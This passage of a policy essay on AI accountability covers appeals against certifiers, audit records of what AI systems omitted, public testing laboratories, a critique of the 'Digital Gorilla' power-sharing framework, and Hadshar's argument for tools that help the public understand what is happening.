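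Letting outsiders appeal too would expose some bad approvals. A patients' group, for example, could challenge a certifier's approval of software it believes is dangerous. But competitors could use appeals to delay a rival's product. Requiring new evidence with each objection, and keeping the product on sale during the review unless the danger is serious, would limit that abuse.

### Records of what a system left out

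Readers cannot tell from a summary alone which documents were left out. An organization can keep a record of what its AI system found but did not use, such as the documents ranked just below the cut-off or the applicants it screened out. Storing these records takes few resources compared with having someone read them.

Staff don't have to check many summaries. If a system leaves something important out of 5% of its summaries, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such summary. At half an hour each, checking all 60 would take 30 hours. Staff need to compare them with the original documents, because a second summary from the same system may have the same gap.

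These records contain private information about people who never got the job or the benefit, so organizations need to limit who can see the records and how long they keep them. The records also can't show a document that was never in the system's collection. Staff can help find such gaps by adding a case they know should change the answer and checking whether the system reports it.

### Public capacity to test

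Public laboratories could repeat some of the tests that private evaluators had run, as the college engineers did in Gujarat. The engineers worked for institutions that never audited this class of plant, so they had no clients among the plants to protect. If private evaluators examined 30 models a year and a public laboratory repeated a fifth of the examinations at $5 million each, the laboratory would need $30 million a year.

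The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a research centre that the government would fund but not run as an ordinary agency, so that it could compete with industry for staff. The centre would develop ways to measure and evaluate models. It would take years to build and would draw on the same small pool of experts as the evaluators it checked.

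A public laboratory needs a legal right to test models, as well as money and staff. If it relied on developers' goodwill for access, it would face the same pressure as a private evaluator not to offend them. It could also face pressure from the president who controls its budget. Several public laboratories, in different countries or run by different states, would be harder for one politician to silence.

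### Dividing power among four parties

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want to apply the constitutional idea of separated powers to AI. They argue that some AI systems have become a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They count a system as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or overrule it. They do not claim that such a system is conscious or a legal person.

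One framework distinguishes five kinds of power that each of four actors may hold: economic power, control over information, control over the stories people tell about it, accepted authority, and physical force. It proposes spreading authority over many centres so that the actors can check one another. The framework helps identify when one actor holds several kinds of power at once. For example, a company may supply an AI evaluator, own the data behind it and publish the ranking based on it, even if each kind of power looks modest separately.

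The comparison with a constitution is less convincing. A legislature can check a president because its members have their own interests and voters. An AI system that a company trains, owns and can switch off is no check on that company, and treating the two as separate actors could help the company avoid blame. A corporation is also an actor without a mind, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out, but a court can seize its assets. An AI system normally has no assets, so compensation has to come from the people who built or used it. If a system did pursue its own aims, being able to stop it would matter more than balancing its power.

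An example from Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues shows how quickly people can sometimes overrule a system. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to set grades. The algorithm marked down many students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government returned to teachers' assessments within days. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues see a loss of legitimacy that the algorithm could not repair. But the students could act because they all got their results at the same time and could compare them with the grades their teachers had expected. Job applicants whom software rejects one by one don't get their results together, and they usually have nothing to compare them with.

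### Helping people to see what is happening

Hadshar makes the case for epistemic interventions, which are measures that help people understand what is happening and act together on it, such as a tool that traces a claim to its source. She argues that control of information has often played a part in coups and the decline of democracies, so it will probably matter again. If everyone understood their own interests correctly, a leader would struggle to win a referendum or legislative vote that concentrated power, unless it really would benefit most people.

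She accepts that this would not block every route, because a leader might become strong enough to ignore public opinion or make a deal with powerful companies. In the first case, she asks why people would not have seen the danger coming and organized in time. She wrote the argument quickly, as a deliberately favourable case, and expected others to raise objections.

One objection is that the history shows only that people who seize power find it useful to control information, not that better information would have stopped them. Researchers also disagree about whether attacks on free expression usually come first when a democracy declines. And knowledge is not enough if nobody acts on it. Australian ministers had been told about Robodebt's false debts years before they ended the scheme, and in Gujarat accurate reports mainly changed the behavior of the plants most at risk of action by the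 regulator.

Still, every remedy described here relies on somebody noticing a problem, and tools for checking claims cost much less than a national laboratory. They would be most useful to journalists, courts and campaign groups that already have some means of acting on what they find. But these tools could have the same small, unnoticed biases as AI advisers, so users should regularly compare them with tools built on different data.
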